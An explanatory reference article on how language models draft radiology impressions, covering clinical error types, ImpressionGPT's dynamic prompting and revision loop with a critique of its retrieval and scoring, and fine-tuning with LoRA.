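# How reliable are radiology impressions written by language models? Dynamic prompting and the evidence for clinical safety

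## What an impression is and how a language model writes one

A radiology report is a written account of a medical imaging examination, such as an X-ray, a CT scan or an MRI scan. It is written by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, and usually read by the doctor who ordered the examination. Most of the medical content is in two parts. The findings describe what the radiologist saw, and the impression gives the main conclusions and any recommendation. Since 2018 researchers have built programs that draft the impression from the text of the findings. The current ones are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Rad AI and the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, reports that commercial drafting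 products are already in wide use. There is still dispute about how far doctors can rely on these drafts and how best to improve them.

### Who reads the impression

Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, a report opens with the patient's details and the relevant clinical information. The body covers the technique, the findings, any limits of the examination and a comparison with earlier scans. An impression follows unless the report is brief. It should give a specific diagnosis when possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the findings) where appropriate, and suggestions for follow-up.

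The case for automating the impression has relied on a claim that most doctors read only that part of the report. *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) puts the share at over half, citing publications from 1988 and 2011. Newer figures are much lower. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report* (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026), 17.4% of 1,253 doctors surveyed in France said they read only the conclusion, another name for the impression, of CT and MRI reports. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, from South Africa, 19.9% of 146 clinicians agreed that they read only the closing comment. Doctors may overstate how much they read, and only 7.4% of those the French survey reached replied.

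In the French survey, 81% of respondents always read the impression, while 37.5% always read the findings. Nearly a third used the impression to decide whether to read the findings, and 55.7% copied it word for word into the patient's record, where the next doctor may read it without the findings. Seven percent admitted to a medical error because they had not read a report carefully. *Radiology Report Risk Avoidance Reminder* (Flint, 2025) warns emergency physicians that if they only glance at the impression during a busy shift, they will miss any findings that the radiologist left out of it or contradicted by mistake.

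### More than a shorter version of the findings

An invented CT report makes it easier to see what the radiologist adds.

> **Invented report: CT of the chest with contrast**
>
> **Clinical question:** 67-year-old with sudden breathlessness. Pulmonary embolism?
>
> **Comparison:** None.
>
> **Findings:** Definite filling defects in the segmental arteries of the right lower lobe. The right ventricle is not enlarged. Solid 14 mm nodule with spiculated edges in the left upper lobe. Small right pleural effusion. Mild degenerative change in the thoracic spine.
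>
> **Impression:** 1. Acute pulmonary embolism in the right lower lobe, without signs of strain on the heart. 2. Left upper lobe nodule, suspicious for lung cancer. Recommend PET/CT or biopsy.

Filling defects are gaps in the contrast dye where something, here a clot, blocks an artery. The words "embolism" and "cancer" don't appear in the findings. The radiologist inferred the clot from the gaps and the patient's sudden breathlessness, and the possible cancer from the nodule's size and spiky edge. The radiologist left out the effusion (a little fluid around the lung) and the worn spine because neither changes what the referring doctor must do next. The embolism comes first because it can kill quickly. The advice on PET/CT or biopsy is new text that isn't in the findings.

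Radiologists have to combine the imaging findings with clinical information to write an impression, as Lanzafame, Gulli and colleagues point out in *Chatbots in Radiology* (2025). The referring doctor can help by asking a well-defined clinical question, which may let the radiologist offer a few likely diagnoses instead of a textbook list, according to the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025).

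General-purpose language models have difficulty selecting what to include in an impression. In the 200 cancer CT reports that Phadke and colleagues studied, the radiologists' impressions averaged 41 words in about three items, while those a general-purpose model wrote from the same reports averaged 75 words in more than six items.

### What the model receives and what it does not

The input is text that always includes the findings. Some systems add the clinical question, the type of scan or the technique, which can make the impression more accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe a normal ankle X-ray where only the background section recorded that it was the left ankle. A model given only the findings wrote "normal right ankle", while their own model, which also used the background, got the side right.

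A text-only model does not receive the images, so it cannot check the findings against the scan. Some systems also take in the X-ray, such as the one in *Improving Radiology Summarization with Radiograph and Anatomy Prompts* (2022). If the radiologist in the invented case had overlooked the nodule, a text-only model could not be expected to restore it. If a dictation error had put the nodule in the right lung, a faithful draft would repeat the error. A study that compares impressions with findings therefore measures faithfulness to a text that may be wrong about the patient.

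### How the text comes out

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the input, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it reaches an end marker. With $X$ for the input and $y_1, \ldots, y_L$ for the tokens of the impression $Y$, the standard formula is

$$p(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, X)$$

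The probability of an impression is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the input and the tokens before it. Nothing in this procedure checks a finished sentence against the findings. A "no" may be a single token, and leaving it out reverses the meaning of a sentence that still reads well. Stock phrases are also more likely to be generated because they were common in the training text. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) reports that "no significant interval change" made up 34% of one early system's outputs, compared with 17% of the impressions radiologists wrote.

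A prompt is the text that a user gives a large language model. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the new findings but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds a few examples, which here are past findings with the impressions that radiologists wrote for them. Retrieval is a search through past reports for those most similar to the new one. A dynamic prompt is a few-shot prompt that uses retrieval to select examples for each case. *An Iterative Optimizing Framework for Radiology Report Summarization with ChatGPT* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes ImpressionGPT, which uses dynamic prompts with ChatGPT. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains it further on examples of the task and so changes its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities.

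### Seven ways for a draft to go wrong

Each row below puts one error into the impression of the invented report.

| Error | In the draft | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No mention of the nodule | Nobody investigates a possible cancer |
| Fabrication | "Enlarged lymph nodes in the chest", which the findings do not mention | The suspected cancer looks more advanced than it is |
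| Wrong side | "Right upper lobe nodule" | Doctors plan a biopsy of the wrong lung |
| Lost negation | "The right ventricle is enlarged" | Doctors consider clot-dissolving drugs, with their risk of bleeding, on a false basis |
| Changed certainty | "Possible pulmonary embolism" | Treatment waits for another test |
| Wrong priority | The spine first, the embolism last | A hurried reader misses the emergency |
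| Unsuitable recommendation | "Repeat CT of the nodule in 12 months" | A cancer has a year to grow |

All seven could change treatment here, but only because they concern the clot or the nodule. The same errors in a sentence about the spine would probably do no harm, and leaving the spine out is good practice. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026) therefore counts a missing finding as an omission only if its absence would affect diagnosis, management or a clinical decision. The error types in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* also depend on consequences, and include anatomical mislabelling that could lead to action at the wrong site. A draft can also name the wrong organ or severity. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) lists both, along with naming the wrong side, and its example of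 wrong severity is "faint" tracer uptake written for "extreme".

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A doctor preparing a lung biopsy will look at the scan, so they have a fair chance of noticing before the procedure that the impression names the wrong side. An omission is harder to notice because the remaining text looks complete. An impression that gives findings the wrong priority can pass a fact-by-fact check because every sentence in it is true.

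Certainty is hard to convey even when a person writes the impression. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* (Farmer, Bourne and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 15 phrases that express how sure a radiologist is. Radiologists and referring doctors agreed on the meaning of only one, "diagnostic of". A model that swaps one such phrase for another may therefore change the meaning more than its developers expect.

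Some evidence on where models make mistakes comes from the related task of rewriting reports for patients. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested whether summaries reflected terms that had been substituted in the reports. GPT-5-mini's summaries failed to reflect 23.7% of anatomical terms and 22.3% of certainty terms, but only 8.1% of disease names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed much the same pattern. The rates do not carry over to impressions, because a summary for patients may drop anatomical detail on purpose and both models are well behind the best of late 2026. The pattern is still relevant, because a draft impression can name the right disease but get its location or likelihood wrong.

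### Before large language models

Zhang and colleagues described their 2018 system as the first attempt to generate impressions from findings. They collected 87,127 X-ray reports from Stanford Hospital and trained a neural network on 70% of them. At each step the network could either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the findings. A separate component processed the background section. Putting the background text in front of the findings had worsened an existing network's results, presumably because it could not distinguish the two.

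One board-certified radiologist then compared 100 generated impressions with the human originals, without knowing which was which. The radiologist judged 51 pairs roughly equal, preferred the machine's version in 16 and preferred the human one in 33. The well-known figure that 67% of the summaries were "at least as good" as human ones combines the first two groups. Later accounts report this result less precisely. Phadke and colleagues, for instance, write that "radiologists" rated the impressions equivalent in 67% of cases, although there was only one radiologist, who rated 51% roughly equal. In a separate sample of 100 outputs, 24 lacked critical information and 8 contained inaccurate or spurious statements. The model also tended to leave out follow-up advice, which the findings often do not contain.

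A year later, Zhang and colleagues, members of the same group, reported that about 30% of the earlier outputs contained factual errors or inconsistencies, and wrote that this made such a system unusable in practice. Part of the problem was that training rewarded similarity to the radiologist's wording. In their example, the radiologist had reported a pneumothorax (air around the lung), but a summary that said there was none shared more words with the radiologist's impression than a correct summary did.

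Their remedy was a second reward. A program called CheXpert read the generated and the human impression and recorded whether each mentioned certain observations, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, as present. The factual score $r_C$ was the share of observations on which the two agreed. Training then raised the sum

$$r = \lambda_1 r_R + \lambda_2 r_C$$

where $r_R$ is a ROUGE score, which counts shared words or word sequences, and the two weights set the balance. On the Stanford reports, a measure of factual accuracy that penalises both missed and false observations rose from 55.9 to 64.5 out of 100. Two radiologists ranked the results for 50 reports, and in 72% of comparisons the new model's impression was at least as correct and complete as the human one.

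This was a clear but narrow improvement over the earlier network. The reward used the human impression, rather than the findings, as the ground truth, and it measured only whether a condition was present. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that it missed wrong adjectives, and it would also have missed a wrong side or a poor order of items. In *Word Graph Guided Summarization for Radiology Findings*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2021) addressed a different weakness by giving their model a graph of the important words in the findings and the links between them. They reasoned that an impression must describe how observations relate as well as name them.

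### The two public collections

Most hospitals cannot publish their reports, so much of the research relies on two sets of chest X-rays with patients' identities removed. The larger, MIMIC-CXR, contains 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients at one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*). Access is free, but users must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to share the data.

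OpenI, also known as the Indiana University collection, is far smaller. Its creators gathered 3,996 reports and 8,121 images, but the released set holds 3,955 reports and 7,470 images, according to the review *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)*, so papers give different totals. Researchers also filter the set differently. Zhang and colleagues kept 2,691 reports to test their Stanford model on another institution's style. The model scored 34.6 out of 100 for the longest word sequence shared with the human impression, compared with 47.1 on Stanford's own reports, which covered twelve body parts.

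Ma and colleagues tested ImpressionGPT on both collections. Neither contains CT or MRI reports, which usually have longer findings and so give the model more to select from. A good score on these collections is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would handle a case like the invented one.

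## The view that similar past reports in the prompt are enough

Supporters of dynamic prompting think a hospital can get better drafts without training a model on its own reports. They argue that a general-purpose model already handles medical English, and that its main weakness is unfamiliarity with how radiologists write impressions, which a few well-chosen examples in the prompt can correct.

In the Microsoft study *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology* (2023), Liu, Hyland and colleagues make this argument by distinguishing tasks that are easy to define in an instruction, such as deciding whether two sentences contradict each other, from tasks that are not. Writing an impression is hard to define because nobody can write down the exact phrasing and style that a particular collection of reports follows. On MIMIC-CXR, GPT-4 without examples scored 22.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which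 measures the longest word sequence shared with the radiologist's impression. Ten random examples raised the score to 28.5, and a hundred raised it to 30.9. A hundred examples similar to the new report raised it to 38.4, so choosing similar examples helped about three times as much as adding ninety more random ones.

Hu (2025) reports that clinicians found drafts more concise and more like a radiologist's writing when the prompt included one or a few examples, although they still saw a significant gap.

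The method is also cheap to set up. Ma and colleagues argue that many specialised fields have neither the data nor the hardware to train a large model. Their system needed a store of old reports, a program to search it and paid access to ChatGPT. In their tuning runs on 500 reports, prompts with 15 similar examples cost about $4, or less than a cent per report.

Perhaps the best argument is that a hospital can replace the model whenever a better one appears. Fine-tuning is lost when the model is replaced, whereas a store of past reports works with any model. Liu and colleagues ran Ma and colleagues' method first with ChatGPT and then with GPT-4. The change raised ROUGE-L from 44.7 to 46.0 on MIMIC-CXR and from 58.8 to 64.6 on OpenI, without any training. A hospital can also correct or extend the store at any time, and a radiologist who distrusts a draft can look up the examples behind it.

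People still build systems this way. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a system that drafts impressions of chest X-rays from similar past cases, with added rules that require citations and stop it from answering when its confidence is low.

### How ImpressionGPT finds similar reports

ImpressionGPT, by Ma and colleagues, is the best-known application of this idea to impressions. It dates from April 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so its scores are out of date. The design is still worth examining closely because its weaknesses don't depend on the age of the model.

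The search starts with CheXpert, the rule-based program that the Stanford group had used to reward factual accuracy. As *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2019) explains, CheXpert finds every mention of a condition, including synonyms and abbreviations such as "ptx" for pneumothorax, and uses the surrounding words to classify each mention as positive, uncertain or negative. If a report mentions a condition more than once, a positive mention overrides an uncertain one, which overrides a negative one.

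The output is 14 labels. Twelve cover abnormalities such as pneumonia, fracture, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and pleural effusion. The other two cover medical devices and reports with no abnormal finding. ImpressionGPT gives each label one of four codes:

- 1 if the condition is present
- 0 if the report rules it out
- −1 if the report is uncertain or ambiguous about it
- 2 if the report doesn't mention it

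CheXpert itself leaves the last kind blank. Ma and colleagues filled the blanks with 2 so that they could calculate distances.

Each report thus becomes a list of 14 numbers. For a new report with codes $u_1, \ldots, u_{14}$ and a past report with codes $v_1, \ldots, v_{14}$, the system calculates the Euclidean distance

$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{14} (u_j - v_j)^2}$$

and retrieves the past reports with the smallest distances. Ma and colleagues chose labels over a comparison of the full texts because labels take little time to compare and little space to store. They also expected reports that share labels to describe similar diseases.

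The retrieved reports then go into the prompt, which begins with an instruction to act as a chest radiologist, a description of the task and a simple rule. The reports follow as question and answer pairs, with the findings as the question and the radiologist's impression as the answer. ChatGPT's programming interface lets a developer write the model's side of a conversation as well as the user's, so the old impressions appear in the prompt as ChatGPT's earlier answers. The last question contains the new findings and has no answer yet.

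### How the system revises its own draft

Ma and colleagues did not trust the first answer, so they added a loop:

1. ChatGPT drafts an impression from the dynamic prompt.
2. The system compares the draft with the impression of each retrieved report, using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and takes the average.
3. If the average is above a threshold, the draft goes back into the prompt with a sentence calling it an excellent impression. Otherwise it goes back with a sentence calling it a negative one.
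4. ChatGPT writes a new draft. The prompt now tells it to stay close to the good example, avoid the bad ones and keep the text short.

For a draft $y$ and the retrieved impressions $I_1, \ldots, I_N$, the score in the second step is

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{ROUGE-1}(y, I_i)$$

After the last round the system outputs the draft with the highest score, according to the first version of the paper, *ImpressionGPT* (2023).

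The final settings were 15 retrieved reports, a threshold of 0.7 and 17 rounds. The prompt kept one good draft and as many bad ones as would fit. With 18 reports, the scores levelled off and the prompt could exceed ChatGPT's input limit. Running more than 17 rounds added cost without improving the scores. The full loop cost about $60 for 500 reports, or 12 cents each, which is low but 15 times the price of the dynamic prompt alone.

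Ma and colleagues chose these settings using 500 of the 1,606 reports in their final test set. Tuning on separate reports would have been cleaner. The reuse probably inflated the results only a little, because thresholds between 0.5 and 0.75 gave ROUGE-1 scores within about one point of each other, and going from 7 to 17 rounds added less than two points.

### The results in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested the two parts of the system separately and together, on the 1,606 MIMIC-CXR reports and 576 OpenI reports. A fixed prompt used the same examples for every patient. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores against the impression the radiologist wrote.

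| Method | MIMIC-CXR | OpenI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 33.29 | 33.48 |
| Dynamic prompt | 45.14 | 42.07 |
| Fixed prompt with the loop | 35.68 | 46.63 |
| Dynamic prompt with the loop | 54.45 | 66.37 |

Similar examples brought the drafts closer to what the radiologist wrote. On MIMIC-CXR, they raised the score by almost 12 points, while the loop added little unless the examples were similar. On OpenI, the loop with fixed examples scored higher than similar examples without the loop. Ma and colleagues attribute this to OpenI's smaller collection of reports (2,400, compared with 122,014 for MIMIC-CXR), which offered fewer close matches.

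For comparison, ChatGPT without examples or the loop scored 20.48 on MIMIC-CXR and 12.03 on OpenI. The best earlier method, a trained network from *Graph Enhanced Contrastive Learning for Radiology Findings Summarization* (2022), scored 49.13 and 64.97. ImpressionGPT beat that network on both collections without training, except on one measure for OpenI that counts shared word pairs. It also beat a version of GPT-3 that Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned on OpenI, which scored 53.33.

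ImpressionGPT's lead in factual consistency looked much larger, with an F1 score of 80.09 on MIMIC-CXR compared with 54.52 for the best earlier method. As in the Stanford group's work, a program (here CheXbert) checks whether the draft and the radiologist's impression mention the same observations. The F1 score is lower when the draft misses observations or adds false ones.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same collections, the advantage shrank. Their ChatGPT version scored 63.9 for factual consistency on MIMIC-CXR, 16 points below the original result, and their GPT-4 version scored 64.9. The earlier method scored about 54.5 in both papers, so they probably used the same measure. On ROUGE-L, the GPT-4 version scored slightly below the trained network on MIMIC-CXR (46.0 against 47.1) and matched it on OpenI. Liu and colleagues concluded that prompting had matched training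 on this task, which is a more modest claim than the original but still impressive for a model that had not been trained on the reports.

The method seems to need more data than Ma and colleagues suggest. They describe their data as a small set of 5 to 20 samples, which counts only the examples in one prompt. The system chose those examples from a far larger store of past reports. When they cut the store for MIMIC-CXR to 10,000 reports, ROUGE-1 fell from 54.45 to 48.32, just below the best earlier method. A small hospital with few past reports could therefore lose much of the benefit.

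The two versions of the paper also give different sizes for the store. *ImpressionGPT*, the 2023 version, reports a score of 54.45 from searching 10,000 randomly chosen MIMIC-CXR reports. The later version gives the same score for the full set of 122,014. Unless something else changed that neither version mentions, one of these descriptions must be wrong.

### Label codes that put the wrong report first

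The design has two faults that would matter even with a much better model. Both criticisms, including the worked examples, are this reference's own analysis.

The first fault is in the codes. Suppose a new report describes an enlarged heart and a pneumothorax but doesn't mention pleural effusion. Two past reports also describe an enlarged heart. Report A says there is no pneumothorax and doesn't mention effusion. Report B describes a pneumothorax and says there is no effusion. All other labels are the same.

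| Report | Cardiomegaly | Pneumothorax | Effusion | Distance from the new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New report | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Past report A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Past report B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A radiologist would pick B as the better example because it shows how to write an impression for a patient with a pneumothorax, but the system ranks A first. A's impression may well say that there is no pneumothorax, which would be dangerous to copy for a patient who has one.

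This happens because the codes are only names for categories, but the formula uses them as quantities. "Present" and "absent" are opposites, yet their codes differ by only 1. "Absent" and "not mentioned" often mean much the same to a reader, since radiologists differ in how many normal results they list, but their codes differ by 2. The codes for "uncertain" and "not mentioned" differ by 3. Because the formula squares each difference, a past report that contradicts the new one on eight labels (a distance of about 2.8) ranks above a report whose only mismatch is "uncertain" against "not mentioned" (a distance of 3).

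Such mismatches can occur without any real diagnostic doubt. Johnson and colleagues give "The cardiac contours are stable" as an example of ambiguous language, which is coded −1. One radiologist might write that sentence about a heart that another wouldn't mention.

The fault matters less when the store is large and the case is common. If the store contains 15 reports with the same codes as the new one, all 15 are at distance 0 and the spacing of the codes has no effect. The fault matters most for rare combinations of findings and for small stores, which are also the cases where a model most needs a good example.

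Two reports can match on every label and still describe different findings, because the labels don't record the side, size or exact place of an abnormality. A trace of fluid on the left gets the same code as a large effusion on the right. The fourteen labels are also specific to the chest, so they would be little use for choosing examples for a CT scan of the abdomen or an MRI scan of the knee.

A different measure of similarity would correct the ranking in the example. Two recent systems that write whole reports from chest X-rays use methods that would put B ahead of A. *AR-RRG* (2026) first looks for past reports whose labels match completely and, if there are none, for reports that match on the positive findings. *STRIVE* (Maeng, Kang and Suk, 2026) treats each condition as on or off in the comparison and gives rarer conditions more weight. The wrong ranking is therefore a fault in ImpressionGPT's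 search and isn't an argument against retrieval in general.

### A loop that rewards likeness to other patients

The second fault is harder to repair because it lies in the criterion for a good draft. The loop scores each draft by comparing it with 15 other patients' impressions and never checks it against the new patient's findings. Those findings remain in the prompt, so ChatGPT can still use them, but the system doesn't use them to score drafts or choose the output.

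Take an X-ray that shows free air under the diaphragm, which can mean that the bowel has a hole in it and the patient needs surgery. CheXpert has no label for this. Suppose that the rest of the report is normal and that all the retrieved impressions read "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a stock phrase for a normal heart and lungs. ChatGPT writes two drafts:

> **Draft 1:** Free air under the diaphragm. No acute cardiopulmonary process.
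>
> **Draft 2:** No acute cardiopulmonary process.

ROUGE-1 can be calculated here as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Draft 1 shares four words with each retrieved impression, and the two texts have 13 words in total, so it scores 8/13, or 0.62. That is below the threshold, so the system labels it a bad example. Draft 2 scores 1.0, so the system labels it excellent and prompts for more like it. The system finally outputs Draft 2, which doesn't mention the emergency.

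In real cases, the 15 retrieved impressions are rarely identical. Even so, words about something specific to this patient lower the score unless the retrieved patients have it too.

A real case in the supplement to Ma and colleagues' paper shows the same pull. The findings describe a moderately enlarged heart and patchy opacities at the base of the left lung, which might be atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) or infection. The heart is normal in the three nearest retrieved reports. Their impressions are nearly identical, and all three include the caveat that infection is not excluded "in the correct clinical setting".

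ImpressionGPT's final draft opens with "Moderate cardiomegaly with patchy opacities in the left lung base". It then names atelectasis as the likely cause and adds that infection or aspiration is still possible. The draft scores about 0.51 on average against those three impressions. Without the words "Moderate cardiomegaly with", it would have scored about 0.56. That omission would have been acceptable here, because the radiologist also left out the enlarged heart. But the score would also have risen if the enlarged heart had been new and important.

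A score of 0.51 is also well below the threshold of 0.7. A draft can average more than 0.7 only if the retrieved impressions closely resemble one another. When they don't, even the radiologist's own impression could fall below the threshold, and the loop would have only bad examples to use. The "excellent" label probably goes mainly to drafts for routine cases, where the loop is least needed.

The case also shows that the reported score has little to do with certainty, since it rose as the draft became more confident than either the findings or the radiologist. The findings describe the opacities as "potentially atelectasis", and the radiologist wrote that they "may reflect" it. With the dynamic prompt alone, ChatGPT wrote "possibly reflecting atelectasis", and the draft scored 57.78 against the radiologist's impression. The final draft used "likely reflecting" and scored 68.42, the highest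 of all. A doctor who reads "likely" may be slower to treat an infection.

Maeng and colleagues address this second fault with a method that would also work for impressions. In their system, the retrieved reports guide the style, the current patient's structured findings supply most of the content, and a separate step checks whether those findings support the finished text. The checker can still be wrong, but it compares the report with findings from the right patient.

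### Whether the search used the radiologist's conclusions

The scores on MIMIC-CXR would also be too high if the labels for the test reports came from the radiologists' impressions. Ma and colleagues write that CheXpert labels the findings section of the new report, which is the only method that would work in a hospital, where the impression doesn't exist yet. But researchers can also download ready-made CheXpert labels for MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson and colleagues derived from the impression whenever a report had one. If the test labels came from that file, the search would have used each radiologist's conclusion to find past reports with the same conclusion.

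*ImpressionGPT* describes labels taken from the findings, but neither its supplement nor the instructions for its public code confirm this. The supplement gives the settings, the costs and the example above, but not the section that the labels came from. The instructions for the code, which Ma, Wu and colleagues released, tell users to set file paths for the training and test labels but don't name the section either.

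The example in the supplement gives some reason to worry (this is also the reference's own analysis). The third-nearest report has a normal heart, and its findings mention neither atelectasis nor infection. The new findings mention an enlarged heart, atelectasis and a possible infection. If CheXpert counts an infection as pneumonia, the gap on that label alone is 3, and it would be odd for such a report to rank third out of 122,014. But the two impressions match very well. Both mention an opacity that may be atelectasis, with infection or aspiration not excluded, and neither mentions the heart.

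The replication is consistent with a leak but doesn't prove one. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4 given 100 similar examples, chosen by a general measure of text similarity, with GPT-4 in the ImpressionGPT system, where CheXbert labels guided the choice. With ImpressionGPT, the factual score on MIMIC-CXR rose from 47.4 to 64.9. On OpenI, which the ready-made label file doesn't cover, it fell from 47.3 to 46.5, even though ROUGE-L rose by almost five points. The much larger store of examples for MIMIC-CXR could also explain the difference. Rerunning the search with labels taken only from the findings would show whether the factual score stays as high. Until someone does this, the score of 80.09 is poor evidence that the drafts were accurate.

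### What Ma and colleagues say about safety

Ma and colleagues argue that the loop significantly reduces the chance of biased or invented statements because it uses automatic evaluation to constrain what ChatGPT writes. They add that the system only offers a reference for clinicians, who make the final decision.

The first part of this reply is doubtful. The automatic evaluation would give a lower score to a draft containing a fabrication unlike anything in the retrieved impressions. But if most of those impressions recommend a follow-up CT scan, a draft that recommends one without good reason scores higher than a draft that doesn't. The loop may therefore encourage plausible fabrications, which are harder for a busy reader to spot than strange ones. The second part may well be right, but it works only if radiologists notice what is wrong with a fluent draft.

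They also say that removing patients' identities before processing is enough to protect privacy. Dynamic prompting involves more patients than usual, because every prompt contains the reports of up to 15 other patients as well as the new one. A hospital that uses an outside company's model has to either remove the identities from all its stored reports or have an agreement that allows it to send them.

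Ma and colleagues report no evaluation by radiologists in the main paper, but they plan to have experts assess the drafts during the loop in future work. The nearest substitute is a small test by Liu and colleagues, in which one radiologist compared impressions from their GPT-4 version with the originals. For 80 OpenI reports, the radiologist preferred the human impression in 28.8% of cases and GPT-4's in 26.3%, and judged most of the rest equivalent. For 40 MIMIC-CXR reports, the radiologist preferred GPT-4's impression in 57.5% of cases and the human one in 25%.

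This is a good result for a model that had no training on radiology reports for the task. But it is one radiologist's preference on 120 reports, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologist's own style will have influenced it. A preference also doesn't show how many drafts contained an error that could harm a patient. Across their tests, GPT-4 occasionally made mistakes, such as treating "hyperinflated" lungs, which are abnormal, as equivalent to "well-expanded" ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that safety-critical uses still required a human in the loop.

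## The view that the model must be trained on radiology reports

On chest X-rays, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4, given similar past reports in its prompt, did about as well as a network trained for the task. Supporters of fine-tuning doubt that this holds for the rest of radiology. A department writes impressions according to many small habits, such as which minor findings to leave out and how firmly to word a suspicion. These habits are hard to put into an instruction, and 15 examples can show only some of them. Training on hundreds of thousands of reports exposes a model to these habits in both common and rare cases. One supporter quoted by TechTarget adds that a custom model can learn how an individual radiologist words an impression.

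The best evidence for this view is *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o* (August 2025), in which Zheng, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o against LLM-RadSum, a model they had trained on 956,219 CT and MRI reports. Three senior radiologists and two clinicians judged the impressions that both models wrote for 1,800 reports. According to Carey, in *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?*, they found 88.9% of LLM-RadSum's impressions completely consistent with the original report, compared with 43.1% of GPT-4o's. They judged 81.5% of LLM-RadSum's impressions safe to sign without changes, whereas 74.7% of GPT-4o's needed small corrections first. *Specialised AI Model Surpasses GPT-4o in Radiology Report Summarisation* reports that GPT-4o tended to add redundant text or over-diagnose negative findings. The training more than made up for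 LLM-RadSum's base, Llama 2, a general model that is older and weaker than GPT-4o.

*MammoWise* (2026) compares prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning on a related task, writing mammogram reports. The task included assigning a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With the best prompt, the model MedGemma chose the right category in 25% of cases. Retrieval raised this to 32% and fine-tuning to 64%, or 75% when the model produced one field of the report at a time. A category is either right or wrong, so the gain can't come from wording alone. But the test involved interpreting images, and examples in a prompt may do little to improve that skill.

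### How a model learns from past impressions

A hospital already has the training data, because every finished report pairs findings with an impression. Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, used the standard training method, teacher forcing. The training program gives the model the findings and the first few tokens of the radiologist's impression. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the radiologist's next token, then repeats this for the token after that. The program always supplies the radiologist's earlier words, even where the model would have written something else.

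The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For findings $X$, an impression with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_L$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, X)$$

A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the model gave it 10%.

The invented chest CT report shows how training can teach priorities. The radiologist's impression begins with "Acute pulmonary embolism", so training on that report makes the model more likely to put an embolism first. The impression stops after the advice on the nodule, so the model also becomes more likely to produce the end marker at that point and less likely to add a sentence about the worn spine. Over thousands of reports, the model can learn to rank findings and keep impressions short without anyone stating a rule.

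The same formula ignores clinical importance. If the model gives the radiologist's word a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.30 whether the word is "left" or "recommend". The formula also treats every past impression as correct, so if radiologists at a hospital often forget to mention small nodules, the model learns to leave them out. If they add facts from a phone call with the referring doctor, the model learns to write statements that its input doesn't support.

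### Training a small set of added parameters

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, which takes a lot of memory in a model with billions of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Language models store most of their parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

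$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, while $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. The saving comes from choosing a small rank $r$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but with a rank of 16 the two added matrices have only 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which covers reports on spine MRI, gives the figures for a whole model: training updated 20.4 million of 4.32 billion parameters.

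Training with LoRA doesn't seem to reduce quality much. In Tie and colleagues' tests, two models trained with LoRA scored only 27 to 28 on ROUGE-L, while the best fully trained models scored around 40. But two fully trained models with the same basic design as the LoRA models scored just 28 to 29, so the design is a more likely cause of the gap than LoRA. On the related task of spotting errors in PET/CT reports, adding examples of errors to a Llama model's prompt raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faulty and sound reports) from 80.6% to 81.4%. A Llama model trained with LoRA reached 94.4% in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, although much smaller specialised models did just as well.

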